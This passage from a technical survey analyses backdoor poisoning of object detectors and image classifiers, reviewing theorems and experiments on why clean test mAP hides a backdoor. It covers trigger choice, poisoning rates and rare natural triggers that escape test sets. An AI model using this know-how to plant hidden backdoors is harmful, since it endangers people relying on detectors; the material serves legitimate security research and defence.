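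The version with weight decay is a counterexample to the proposition. It meets the proposition's assumptions of a linear score, a convex loss and fully separate features, and its poison loss is the same function as the penalty with τ = 0. But its minimum moves from w = 4 to w = 3.34 at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. At very low rates, w falls in proportion to the rate, by about 0.045 at 0.1 per cent and about twice that at 0.2 per cent, which is a first-order change. Without weight decay, the proposition does not apply, because the loss keeps falling as v grows and so has no minimum.

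The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds because it concerns only the average score over clean inputs. If half the clean regions show people and half show cars, the average score in the two-feature model is 0 at both w = 4 and w = 3.34, even though every score is closer to 0 at w = 3.34.

The assumptions would be hard to meet in a real detector. Training usually adjusts the feature extractor as well as the last layer, and a patch can cover or alter the features of the object beneath it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning* considers complete separation of the two tasks impractical even in a classifier, because they share a final layer. *BadDet+* presents its analysis as an aid to intuition rather than a full proof. In its COCO experiments, clean mAP fell by 0.8 to 6 points with the penalty.

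Clean accuracy can also stay nearly constant because poisoning lowers it on one class and raises it almost as much on another. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, exactly solve a model with two equally common classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. Poisoning changes the weights, including those that matter for clean inputs, in proportion to the poisoning rate, but clean accuracy changes only in proportion to the square of the rate. This is because the boundary between the classes moves towards one and away from the other. For example, if a clean classifier is right on 93.3 per cent of each class and poisoning shifts the boundary by a tenth of a standard deviation, accuracy falls to 91.9 per cent on one class and rises to 94.5 per cent on the other. The average falls only to 93.2 per cent.

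This result holds without separate trigger features, but only if the two classes are balanced and mirror each other, and the score adds up accuracy over both. A detector has to distinguish each class from many others and from the background, so accuracy can fall in one class without rising by the same amount elsewhere.

Flynn and colleagues prove that, for a family of simple classifiers with unlimited data, the minimum of the joint loss does return to the clean one in the limit of an infinitely strong training trigger. The poisoned cases become so easy to fit that their gradient vanishes, and the clean cases alone then determine the other weights. At ordinary strengths the poisoned cases keep some influence. When Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on two classes with 5 per cent poisoning, clean accuracy was lower with weak triggers than with strong ones. In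 the same limit, the classifier's response to a test-time trigger of fixed strength also fades, which weakens the attack.

### A solution that exists and one that training finds

In the two-feature model, the clean loss stays at 0.018 along the straight line from the clean model (w = 4, v = 0) to the harmless backdoor (w = 4, v = 8). Gradient descent leaves this line at the first step because the direction of steepest descent also lowers w.

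Large networks can behave in the same way. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained a network on a growing series of image tasks and kept all the data from earlier tasks, so that training always minimised the exact joint loss. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task was added. They cite earlier research that found a straight path of low loss from a network's old solution to its joint one, and conclude that the drop is caused by the path training takes. They tried to find a better path by altering the gradients to protect the old tasks, but saw no clear and consistent benefit.

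*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two routes directly in programs that learn by trial and error. For two of its four algorithms, performance on the first task dropped sharply during later training, but it stayed close to its original level along straight lines between versions of the network saved from that training.

A similar gap can prevent training from producing the backdoor. Ma and colleagues found that poisoned data alone seldom made Faster R-CNN miss the person wearing the T-shirt. When they also changed the training procedure, they reached an average attack success rate of up to 94 per cent. The network was therefore able to hold the backdoor, but ordinary training on the poisoned images did not reliably produce it.

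*BadDet+* reports an even clearer case, again with Faster R-CNN, on a traffic sign dataset. Deleting boxes made the detector miss only 4 per cent of triggered signs and left it with a clean mAP of 50.4. With the added penalty, it missed 95 per cent and had a clean mAP of 54.0, against 55.3 for a detector without a backdoor. The comparison is not quite even, because the detectors with the penalty started from one that had already learned the clean traffic signs, while the others started from COCO weights. Still, the same network could miss more triggered signs and have a higher clean mAP than it did after ordinary training with deleted boxes.

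## When one model can learn both tasks without conflict

The two-feature model could learn a backdoor without harming its performance on clean images because its trigger feature was zero in all of them. Several theorems extend this idea to larger families of classifiers and regressors (models that predict a number). Each theorem depends on assumptions about the data, the model and the training.

### Memorization capacity

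*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) considers classifiers with two classes, +1 and −1. The learner chooses from a fixed family of classifiers, such as all those with a straight boundary. One member, h*, labels every input correctly, but the learner does not know which one it is, so it picks a member that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that does not change their true class, gives them the other label and mixes them with the clean examples.

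Whether this can work without harming clean accuracy depends on what Manoj and Blum call the memorization capacity of the family. It is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs with the following property. For each of the 2ᵏ ways of labelling the sets +1 or −1, the family contains a classifier that

- gives all inputs in each set the label chosen for that set, and
- agrees with h* on clean inputs with probability 1.

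Clean inputs practically never fall into these sets, because a classifier that mislabelled them would no longer agree with h*. The capacity therefore measures how much the family can learn about inputs that do not normally occur while still learning the real task. It never exceeds the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

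Manoj and Blum prove that if at least one of the attacker's possible triggers turns inputs into a set that the family can memorise in this way, a backdoor exists that does not reduce accuracy on clean data. They also prove that if the capacity for such sets is zero, no backdoor can meet their conditions. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

The paper's main example is a linear classifier whose inputs have d features, but whose clean inputs all lie in a subspace of s dimensions. The capacity is then at least d − s. For example, if a camera has one dead pixel, that pixel is black in every clean photograph, so its weight does not affect any clean score. If clean scores range from −5 to 5 and lighting the pixel adds 10, every triggered photograph scores at least 5 and the classifier labels it +1. The harmless backdoor in the two-feature model worked the same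 way.

### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

To make the backdoor fail on at most a fraction ε of triggered inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker in Manoj and Blum's theorem needs a number of poisoned examples proportional to

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε

This expression does not include the number of clean examples. If 1,000 poisoned examples are enough alongside 10,000 clean ones (9.1 per cent of the data), they are also enough alongside a million (0.1 per cent).

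This is because the learner in this theorem makes no training errors, so it fits every poisoned example, whether these are a tenth of the data or a thousandth. How well it handles new triggered inputs depends on how many triggered examples it has seen, much as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country.

When a learner accepts some training errors, the share of poisoned images can matter. In the two-feature model with weight decay, the backdoor works at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent but not at 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, a triggered car still scores about −1.8, no matter how many poisoned images there are. Detector training usually includes weight decay and stops before the loss reaches zero, so both the number and the share of poisoned images could matter for detectors.

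### Cases without a free backdoor

Linear classifiers have no spare capacity when their boundary must pass through the origin and the clean data fill a solid convex region on both sides of it. Any incorrect boundary misclassifies a wedge of the region, and some clean inputs fall into that wedge. Manoj and Blum require every small ball inside the region to have a positive probability of containing clean data.

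However, a backdoor can sometimes exist even when the data fill the whole space. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label changes once along the line, and the learner can choose any classifier whose label changes at most five times. Giving one isolated point the wrong label takes two changes, so the classifier can memorise at least two such points, each of which has zero probability of occurring. This backdoor is rather artificial, because the trigger would have to turn every input into exactly the same number.

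The impossibility result also rules out only backdoors that add no errors on clean inputs. If one in 10,000 clean inputs contains the trigger, a working backdoor has to misclassify nearly that share of clean inputs. A linear classifier may have to misclassify more, because its boundary cannot curve around the triggered inputs. Still, an error rate of one in 10,000 is enough to violate the theorem's conditions, and an ordinary test would not detect it.

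In another case, the poison prevents the training loss from reaching zero. Let γ be the largest gap that a linear classifier can leave between its boundary and the nearest clean input. The trigger may move an input by at most γ, the weight vector may have a length of at most 1/γ, and an example adds to the loss unless its score is at least 1 on the correct side. A backdoor has to raise some scores from −1 or less to 1 or more, a change of at least 2, but a shift of γ changes the score by at most γ × 1/γ = 1. So no permitted classifier can fit enough clean and poisoned examples together. An owner who knew that clean data would allow a loss of zero could take the remaining loss as a warning. This would be hard to use with detectors, since their loss seldom reaches zero even on clean data.

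### Filtering and robust learning

Manoj and Blum also compare two defences. Filtering removes enough poisoned examples from the training set that a model can be trained safely on the rest. Robust learning produces a classifier that answers correctly whichever of the possible triggers someone adds. They prove that, with enough clean examples, a method for either task can be used to do the other.

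A filter makes robust learning possible when up to a third of the training set is poisoned, provided it keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a set on which some classifier in the family resists the triggers. Robust learning also makes filtering possible, because a classifier that no trigger can fool will disagree with the false labels, and those disagreements show which examples to remove. The proof of this second result covers poisoned shares α of up to a sixth, but it needs a learning method that tolerates a share of 2α. Because of this factor of two, the tasks are only nearly equivalent.

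The result assumes that the defender knows which triggers are possible. It concerns how much data the tasks require, and extends to computing time only when the robust classifier can be trained efficiently, as it can for some linear problems. Manoj and Blum point out that their proofs do not automatically apply to deep networks, because the VC dimension does not explain how well such networks handle new data.

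### When clean and triggered inputs overlap

Some clean inputs usually fall in the same region of the input space as triggered ones. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) therefore derives bounds on risk that depend on how much clean and triggered inputs overlap. The model estimates the probability that an input belongs to class 1 rather than class 0. The attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, adds the same trigger to it and labels it 0. The risk is the average gap between the model's estimates and the correct probabilities.

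The bounds assume that clean inputs of each class become steadily rarer with distance from the class average. They also require a long enough trigger if it points along the line between the two class averages. If the risk measures absolute differences, the upper bounds are

clean risk ≤ (r + h) / (1 − ρ)

triggered risk ≤ (r + h) / ρ

Here r is the poisoned model's risk on data with the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples as its training set. If the learning method eventually finds the right probabilities, r shrinks as the training set grows. The other term, h, measures the overlap. It is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average along the trigger's direction, taken for the class where that probability is larger.

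At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the first bound divides r + h by 0.95 and the second divides it by 0.05. The guarantee for triggered inputs is therefore 19 times weaker. Take clean data with a bell-shaped distribution, a trigger at right angles to the line between the class averages, and so much training data that r is close to zero:

| Trigger length, in standard deviations of the clean data | Overlap h | Bound on clean risk | Bound on triggered risk |
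|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0455 | 0.048 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.0027 | 0.003 | 0.054 |

When a trigger spans 8 standard deviations of the clean data, the bound on risk for triggered inputs is nearly useless, because this kind of risk can never exceed 1. The bound becomes informative at 12 standard deviations. The clean data's standard deviation in the trigger's direction therefore matters as much as the trigger's length. A trigger of length 6 spans 8 standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.75, and 12 where it is 0.5. For bell-shaped data, Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of a given length gives the lowest clean and triggered risks when it points in the direction where clean data vary least.

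A lower bound shows that overlap between clean and triggered inputs increases error. For example, all clean inputs in a region may belong to class 1, while triggered inputs labelled 0 also occur there. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, if the clean and triggered distributions are equally dense in that region, the best estimate for the poisoned mixture is 0.95 instead of 1. If the triggered distribution is 19 times as dense, the best estimate is 0.5. More training data from the same mixture would bring the model closer to these wrong values.

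Wang and colleagues call a backdoor successful if, as the training set grows, the backdoored model's risks on clean and triggered inputs stay within a constant multiple of a clean model's risk. The clean model's risk keeps falling, but a trigger of fixed length leaves a fixed overlap between clean and triggered data. For the backdoor to succeed on bell-shaped data, the square of the trigger's length therefore has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. If the clean data have no variance in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. Both results assume that learning the poisoned mixture is about as easy as learning the clean data. The definition of success is lenient, since a model whose risk stayed at ten times that of a clean one would pass.

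The theorem requires a straight direction in which the data does not vary, and it is less clear whether images have one. Wang and colleagues consider such directions common because images tend to have far fewer independent sources of variation than pixels. But images with this structure usually lie on a curved surface, which can extend in every direction of the space around it.

Their experiments with image classifiers show that a more distinct trigger can improve performance on both tasks. They trained ResNet networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a square patch in the corner of the image as the trigger. When they raised the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30, on a scale up to 255, accuracy on clean images rose from 90 to 93 per cent and the attack success rate from 87 to 99 per cent.

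### A single poisoned example

Wang and colleagues hold the poisoning rate fixed and leave open whether a backdoor can succeed as the rate shrinks towards zero. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, study the extreme case of one poisoned example among n and prove two kinds of results about its effect on clean data.

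Suppose a linear classifier or regressor is trained with a penalty on the squared weights, and the poisoned example lies entirely in a direction where clean data have zero mean and zero variance. The best model trained with the poisoned example then gives exactly the same output on every clean input as the best model trained without it.

The proof splits the weights into a part along the poisoned direction and a part at right angles to it. The loss on clean examples depends only on the second part, and the loss on the poisoned example depends only on the first. The penalty also separates, because by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of the weights is the sum of the squared lengths of the two parts. Training therefore solves two independent problems. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding a feature to their datasets that was zero in all clean examples. On 100 test inputs, models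 trained with and without the poisoned example gave predictions that were identical to two decimal places.

Requiring a poisoned example to have nothing in common with clean data is much stricter than requiring its trigger to be new. A relabelled photograph of a car with a sticker on it fails the stricter test because clean data also contains cars. This is why w fell in the two-feature model with weight decay, and why the argument in *BadDet+* about separate trigger features fails.

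The other result covers any distribution of clean data and any type of model. It bounds the clean risk by

clean risk ≤ (risk on the poisoned mixture) / (1 − 1/n)

With 1,000 training examples, the divisor is 0.999. The bound holds because clean data make up a share 1 − 1/n of the mixture and errors on the poisoned part cannot be negative, so the clean part cannot contribute more than the total error. The correct answers for clean data and for the mixture differ only at the single poisoned point, which clean inputs practically never coincide with.

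This result compares two risks of the same poisoned model, so it does not prove that poisoning leaves the clean risk unchanged. Both risks could be high if the poisoned example had disturbed the training. The result also treats every training example as a random draw from the mixture, in which case about 37 per cent of large training sets would contain no poisoned example. In Peinemann and colleagues' experiments on seven datasets, clean performance mostly stayed close to the clean model's, with a modest drop in some cases.

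Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, prove a bound specifically for neural networks of a given width and depth. Their attacker adds triggers to a share α of the examples in one class and leaves all labels intact. With high probability,

clean error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × (error on the poisoned training set) + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

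When α is 5 per cent, the multiplier is 4.1, so a network with 1 per cent error on the training set has an error of at most 4.1 per cent on clean data, plus the last term. Even when α is 0, the multiplier is 4, so the bound cannot show that a backdoored network is as accurate as a clean one.

The last term is a bigger problem. Its main part is proportional to width × depth × √(number of classes / number of examples), divided by 1 − α. With ten classes, a width of 500, a depth of 20 and 100,000 examples, this is about 105, which must then be multiplied by an unspecified constant. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for a network of this size unless the constant is tiny or the training set is enormous.

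### Strong and weak triggers

Flynn and colleagues calculate the effect of poisoning for linear models instead of bounding it. They use a Gaussian mixture of two equally common classes, which form bell-shaped clouds of points with the same shape and with averages μ and −μ. The attacker takes a share ρ of the training set, all from class −1, adds a trigger of strength α in a fixed direction v, and changes the labels to +1. The number of features grows with the number of examples, so random errors from limited data do not disappear.

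Two quantities describe the trained model. The benign alignment is the average score of clean examples of class +1, and by symmetry class −1 has the same average with the opposite sign. The trigger alignment is how much the score rises for each unit of trigger strength. The formulas below assume squared-error loss, a penalty on large weights and a trigger direction that is nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes:

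benign alignment = [τ(1 − 2ρ)gμμ + τ²ρ(1 − ρ)gμμgvvα²] / [B + Cα²]

trigger alignment = τρgvv(1 + 2τ(1 − ρ)gμμ)α / [B + Cα²]

B = 1 + τgμμ and C = τρgvv(1 + τ(1 − ρ)gμμ)

The number gμμ is larger when the classes are easier to separate, and gvv is larger when clean data vary little in the trigger's direction. The factor τ accounts for limited data and approaches 1 as the number of examples per feature grows. With all three set to 1 and a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, B = 2 and C = 0.0975, and the formulas become

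benign alignment = (0.9 + 0.0475α²) / (2 + 0.0975α²)

trigger alignment = 0.145α / (2 + 0.0975α²)

| Trigger strength α in training | Benign alignment | Trigger alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.456 | 0.121 |
| 4.5 | 0.468 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.481 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.485 | 0.071 |
| no upper limit | approaches 0.487 | approaches 0 |

At zero trigger strength, the poisoned examples are mislabelled members of class −1, and they lower the benign alignment to 0.450. A stronger trigger makes them easier to distinguish from clean examples, so they interfere less. As trigger strength increases, the benign alignment approaches 0.487, slightly below the 0.5 that a clean training set would give. The gap remains because only 95 per cent of the examples raise the alignment, while the random spread of all the examples, including the poisoned ones, lowers it.

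Accuracy depends on the benign alignment relative to the spread of the scores, not on the alignment alone, because doubling all the weights would double every score and change no decision. With limited data, part of this spread comes from random errors in the weights and does not grow with the alignment, so a higher alignment improves accuracy. Flynn and colleagues estimate this part at about 20 per cent of the variance for a linear classifier of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features and about 9,600 training images. With unlimited data, this part would vanish, and strong triggers would give nearly the same clean accuracy whatever the alignment.

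The trigger alignment peaks at a training strength of about 4.5. Beyond that, a small weight in the trigger's direction is enough to fit the poisoned examples. At test time, a trigger of strength 5 moves the average score of class −1 from −0.468 to +0.35 in a model trained at strength 4.5. In a model trained at strength 20, the same trigger moves the average only from −0.485 to −0.13, and most triggered examples are still classified correctly.

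This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that stronger triggers make a backdoor more successful, but they use the same trigger in training and testing. If the test trigger in the worked example is as strong as the training trigger, the average score of triggered examples keeps rising and approaches +1.

Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-18, which their theory does not cover. The two classes were again aeroplanes and cars, and the trigger was a two-by-two-pixel corner patch. Over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose as the patch used in training got stronger, while the success rate of a patch of fixed strength at test time rose and then fell. Triggers in low-variance directions were the most effective, as in Wang and colleagues' theorem. This suggests that the mechanism is not limited to linear models, but the test involved only two classes.

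### The gap between these theorems and detectors

None of these five papers proves a theorem about object detectors or mAP. Their exact results are for linear models, and their bounds for neural networks are too loose to show that clean accuracy stays the same. The model in the theorems gives one answer for each input, while a detector has to place boxes and separate many classes from a varied background, using features it learns from clean and poisoned images together.

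A theorem about average error would not determine how mAP changes, because mAP gives every class the same weight. Suppose a test set has 20 classes, and one of them accounts for one object in 1,000. If poisoning made the detector miss every object of that class, the share of objects it missed would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the AP of that class had been 0.8, mAP would fall by 4 percentage points.

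## Why a clean test set cannot register the backdoor

The argument that mAP on ordinary test images cannot reveal a backdoor has three premises:

1. mAP depends on a detector only through its outputs on the test images.
2. The test images do not contain the trigger.
3. On images without the trigger, a backdoored detector's outputs nearly match those of a clean detector.

If all three hold, the two detectors have nearly the same mAP.

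The first premise is true by definition, because calculating mAP does not use the detector's weights or its outputs on images outside the test set.

The first two premises logically imply that a detector's mAP on images without the trigger puts no limit on what it does when the trigger is present. For example, a program could check each image for a yellow square, then return a clean detector's output if there is none and an empty list if there is one. On 5,000 test images without yellow squares, this program would have exactly the same mAP as the clean detector, although it would miss every object in every image with a square.

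A detector trained on poisoned images is not built like this program, and learning the backdoor may change its outputs on clean images. Only experiments can show by how much, so the third premise is an empirical claim.

Similar outputs can also score differently on a small test set. A box whose IoU slips from 0.51 to 0.49 changes from a true positive to a false positive, and a tiny change in confidence can swap two detections in the ranking. In the earlier example with four cars, swapping the third and fourth detections would raise AP from 0.6875 to 0.75. With thousands of objects, each such change has very little effect on AP, and many cancel out.

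### Other scores and larger test sets

The same argument applies to every score computed from the detector's outputs on these images, including recall, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and calibration (how well confidence scores match the share of detections that are correct). The program that looks for yellow squares would score the same as the clean detector on every one of these measures.

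A backdoored detector that matches a clean one on every clean image would also have the same AP for every class. Per-class scores can reveal side effects on clean images, as they did for speed-limit signs in *BadNets*, but they do not necessarily identify the class under attack. Ma and colleagues published the AP of all 20 VOC classes for detectors with and without their T-shirt backdoor, which hides people from the detector. For two one-stage detectors, an owner looking for the largest change would have suspected the wrong class. In YOLOv4, AP for people changed by 0.1 points, while AP for cows rose by 5.5. In CenterNet, AP for people rose by 0.8 points, while AP for potted plants fell by 4.7.

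Even measurements that do not use the predicted boxes, such as speed, can miss a backdoor. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that floods the output with false boxes, which slows the detector. On three processors, YOLOv5 took an average of 314 milliseconds per triggered COCO image, compared with 37 for a detector without the backdoor. A speed test on ordinary images would not show this, because the extra boxes appear only when the trigger is present.

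A larger clean benchmark would not reveal the backdoor either. Ten times as many images would reduce the random error in clean mAP to about a third, but would add no information about how the detector behaves on triggered images unless some happened to contain the trigger.

### When the trigger turns up in the test set

A pattern that an attacker invented and pasted into the training images will almost never occur in an independent test set. A physical object might. If it appears in a share q of all images, the probability that n test images include none with the trigger is

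(1 − q)ⁿ

If the trigger is an object that appears in one image out of 10,000, the probability that a test set of 5,000 images contains no image with the trigger is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. The test set would need about 30,000 images to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

The formula assumes that the images are independent. Suppose the 5,000 images are 500 video clips of ten frames each, and any object in a clip is visible in all ten frames. With the same q, the probability of no trigger rises to 95 per cent.

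Attackers can also choose objects for which q is very small. Zhang and colleagues describe using a rare natural object as a secret key. Ma and colleagues use the combination of a blue T-shirt and a cartoon bear, which is much rarer than either feature alone.

Even if the test set contained one or two triggered images, the score would hardly change. Suppose it contains 10,000 people, two of them with the trigger, and the detector misses both. AP for people falls by less than 0.1 points, and mAP over 80 classes by about a thousandth of a point at most. If the class had only ten test objects, the two misses could lower its AP by about 20 points, but mAP would still fall by only about 0.25. These misses also affect the score in the same way as the ordinary ones that every detector makes.

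Triggered test images can work in the attacker's favour when the owner sets aside part of a poisoned dataset for testing, because the test set then also contains false annotations. If some pedestrians carry the trigger and have no box, a clean detector gets a false positive for each one it finds, while a backdoored detector that misses them loses nothing. The backdoored detector could therefore have the higher mAP. Similarly, Manoj and Blum point out that training accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, because the model also fits the poisoned examples. To measure clean mAP, the owner needs test images from a source that the attacker has not tampered with.

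### A common object as the trigger

A common object is a harder case for the attacker. Clean training images will contain it too, with correct labels that contradict the poisoned ones. Suppose a share a of the training images has the trigger and a false label, a share b has it with the true label, and the detector cannot tell the two groups apart. If it gives the false label a probability p, the cross-entropy on these images is proportional to

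−a × log p − b × log(1 − p)

The training loss is smallest when the detector gives the attacker's output a probability of p = a / (a + b), where a is the share of training images that are poisoned and b is the share that are unpoisoned but contain the trigger object. If a is 5 per cent and b is 0.5 per cent, p is 0.91. The detector would therefore make the attacker's mistake whenever the object appeared, including in clean test images.

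The natural cases are 0.5 per cent of the whole training set, or 0.53 per cent of its clean part. A clean test set of 5,000 images from the same source would contain about 26 of them. If the trigger makes every object in the image disappear, the detector misses about 0.53 per cent of all test objects, and an mAP of 50 falls to about 49.7. If the trigger affects only one object per image, and images contain seven objects on average, mAP falls by about 0.04 points.

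| Natural cases, as a share of training images | Odds of false to true label, with 5% poisoned | Probability given to the false label | Images with the trigger among 5,000 clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 26 |
| 5% | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 263 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 1,053 |

With 5 per cent natural cases, the test set contains enough triggered images to lower mAP by a point or more, but the backdoor also becomes unreliable. With 20 per cent, the detector mostly gives the true label, so the backdoor fails. The attacker could restore it by poisoning more images, but mistakes on the natural cases would then lower clean mAP considerably.

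*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) derives a more general version of this calculation for classifiers, based on how common triggered inputs are relative to similar clean ones.

The calculation does not apply if the detector can tell poisoned cases from natural ones. Liu and colleagues used a mug, a common object, and still reported no harm on three measures of performance on clean images. Their poisoned images all showed the same inserted mug, so the detector may have learned to respond to that mug, or to traces of the editing, rather than to mugs in general.

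In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a trigger that already occurs in COCO, a person under an umbrella. They changed the labels in every training image that met their definition of the trigger, 1,779 out of 118,287, or 1.5 per cent. This left no correctly labelled examples to offset the false ones. They measured clean mAP on COCO's 5,000 validation images and do not report removing those with the trigger. At the same rate, about 75 of these images would contain it, with about 150 people under umbrellas. Even so, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell by at most 0.9 points.

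This small drop is compatible with a backdoor that worked on all 75 images. The validation set contains about 11,000 people, so if 150 of them disappeared, AP for people would fall by about 1.4 points and mAP by about 0.02. In another version of the attack, the detector reports the person as a stop sign. The validation set has only 75 real stop signs. If all 150 false stop signs ranked above the real ones, precision for that class could never exceed 75/225, which would limit its AP to 0.33. That would lower mAP by at most about 0.8 points. Per-class AP could have shown the drop, but Zhao and colleagues report only averages over all classes.

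### What could change a detector's clean outputs

Clean performance can also fall when none of the test images contains the trigger. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with everyday triggers such as jeans, wheels and chairs. They excluded human-related triggers such as eyes and hands, which are so common that they could activate the backdoor by accident. On images without the trigger, accuracy was 72 per cent when 20 per cent of the training data was poisoned, compared with 79 per cent without a backdoor.

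Accuracy fell further, to 58 per cent, when the dataset included classes that often appear together in photographs. Wenger and colleagues had expected this, because a network can learn to associate the false label with another object in the relabelled pictures rather than with the trigger. If many of those pictures also show an umbrella, for example, the network may give the false label to clean pictures of umbrellas.

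In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier attacks which changed only labels often needed poisoning rates associated with noticeable losses of clean accuracy. They report a loss of less than 1 per cent for triggers that are easy to distinguish from the rest of the data.

A backdoor may also respond to scenes that resemble the trigger. Zhao and colleagues filmed people with umbrellas in positions that did not count as the trigger. Their detectors made the mistake the attacker intended in 0.5 to 3.9 per cent of these frames on average, depending on the detector and the attack, and in 11 per cent of frames in the worst video. The false alarms in that video occurred mostly when the umbrella was very close to a position that did count. An ordinary test set could contain such near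 misses even if it contained no triggers.

Similar colour alone seems to matter less. *BadDet+* tested red and yellow squares on traffic signs, which are often red or yellow, and found no consistent loss of clean mAP compared with a blue square.

Limited capacity could also force a trade-off between the clean task and the backdoor, as it does for some of the linear classifiers that Manoj and Blum studied. *BadDet+* may offer an example. When the attack changed an object's class, the detector DINO's clean mAP was about four points lower with a multi-coloured square as the trigger than with a blue one. *BadDet+* suggests that the small trigger could not show the complex pattern clearly, so the detector had to sacrifice some clean performance to learn it. The evidence for this trade-off is weak, because in the disappearance attack DINO's clean mAP was as low with a plain red square as with the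 multi-coloured one.

High poisoning rates reduce the number of clean examples. *BadDet+* tested disappearance attacks that only change annotations and found that raising the poisoning rate made them more successful, but mostly with a severe loss of clean mAP. The trigger's side was a tenth of the object's shorter side and had to measure at least 4 pixels, so only objects whose shorter side was at least 40 pixels could carry it. If an attacker deletes the boxes of all such objects, the training set contains no correctly marked example of a large object without a trigger. But in Wenger and colleagues' experiments with jeans as the trigger, clean accuracy rose with the poisoning rate.

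Attackers have a reason to avoid these problems. Zhang and colleagues define a promising attack as one that, among other things, keeps loss low on images without the trigger, and Gu and colleagues similarly required good validation accuracy. An attacker who returns a trained detector can test it first and discard any version whose clean mAP is too low, but one who only publishes a dataset cannot.

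If clean mAP does fall, the owner may reject the detector without learning that it has a backdoor. Suppose 1 per cent of detectors have a backdoor, and 95 per cent of clean detectors and 90 per cent of backdoored ones reach the required mAP. Passing the test then lowers the chance that a detector has a backdoor from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent, and failing it raises the chance only to about 2 per cent.

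## How much clean mAP moves in published experiments

In published comparisons, clean mAP changes by anywhere from a one-point gain to an 18-point loss. Most of the small changes come from researchers testing their own attacks, while the largest losses come from papers that re-ran other people's attacks for comparison.

### Small changes in tests of new attacks

In 2022, Ma and colleagues compared clean and backdoored versions of four detectors for their T-shirt attack. Dridi and colleagues made the same comparison for one mushroom detector in 2026, and Luo and colleagues made it for three detectors trained with zero-sized boxes. The VOC and mushroom scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the COCO scores are averaged over ten IoU thresholds.

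| Test images | Detector | Poisoning rate | Clean mAP | Backdoored mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOv3 | about 3% of images | 86.19 | 86.14 |
| VOC | YOLOv4 | about 3% of images | 85.15 | 86.29 |
| VOC | CenterNet | about 3% of images | 76.50 | 76.53 |
| VOC | Faster R-CNN, altered training | about 3% of images | 79.81 | 79.78 |
| Mushrooms | YOLOv7 | "a small portion" | 95.51 | 95.60 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 5% of objects | 37.4 | 36.9 |
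| COCO | Sparse R-CNN | 5% of objects | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| COCO | TOOD | 5% of objects | 41.7 | 41.1 |

Ma and colleagues write that their one-stage detectors never did worse with the backdoor, although YOLOv3 lost 0.05 points of mAP. They attribute the gains to extra training. To save time, they made each backdoored detector by continuing to train a clean one on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, so it trained on clean images for more epochs (passes over the training set). The YOLOv4 results fit this explanation, since AP rose in 16 of the 20 classes. In YOLOv3, AP rose in ten classes and fell in ten. The average class moved by 1.2 points in either direction, but the changes almost cancelled out in the mean.

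Their dataset probably also helped clean mAP, because they added about 550 photographs to the complete VOC training set without removing any clean examples. The Faster R-CNN result reflects both the altered training procedure and the poisoned data.

The mushroom detector's gain of 0.09 points is doubtful. Dridi and colleagues give the clean detector's mAP as 95.51 in one table and 95.1 in another, and its five class scores average 95.14. The backdoored detector's class scores average 95.56, so the gain was probably about 0.4 points.

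Despite that gain, AP for the deadly *Amanita phalloides*, the class under attack, fell from 91.6 to 87.6, while AP for the other four classes rose by 1.0 to 2.7 points. Precision for the edible *Russula delica* fell from 77.7 to 64.2 per cent. More than a third of the backdoored detector's *Russula delica* detections were therefore false, even without a trigger. AP, which uses no confidence cut-off, still rose for that class, from 97.5 to 98.6.

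All three detectors tested by Luo and colleagues lost a small amount of clean mAP, between 0.5 and 1.0 points.

Chan and colleagues put the scores of their clean detectors in an appendix and state in the main text only that the loss of performance was below 10 per cent. On VOC 2007, their backdoored YOLOv3 detectors scored 78.7 mAP with the attack that makes objects appear, 74.8 when each trigger changed the class of one object, and 73.2 when one trigger changed the class of every object. Unless the first attack raised mAP, the third lowered it by at least 5.5 points, and a loss of 5.5 points is still below 10 per cent.

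### The re-evaluation in BadDet+

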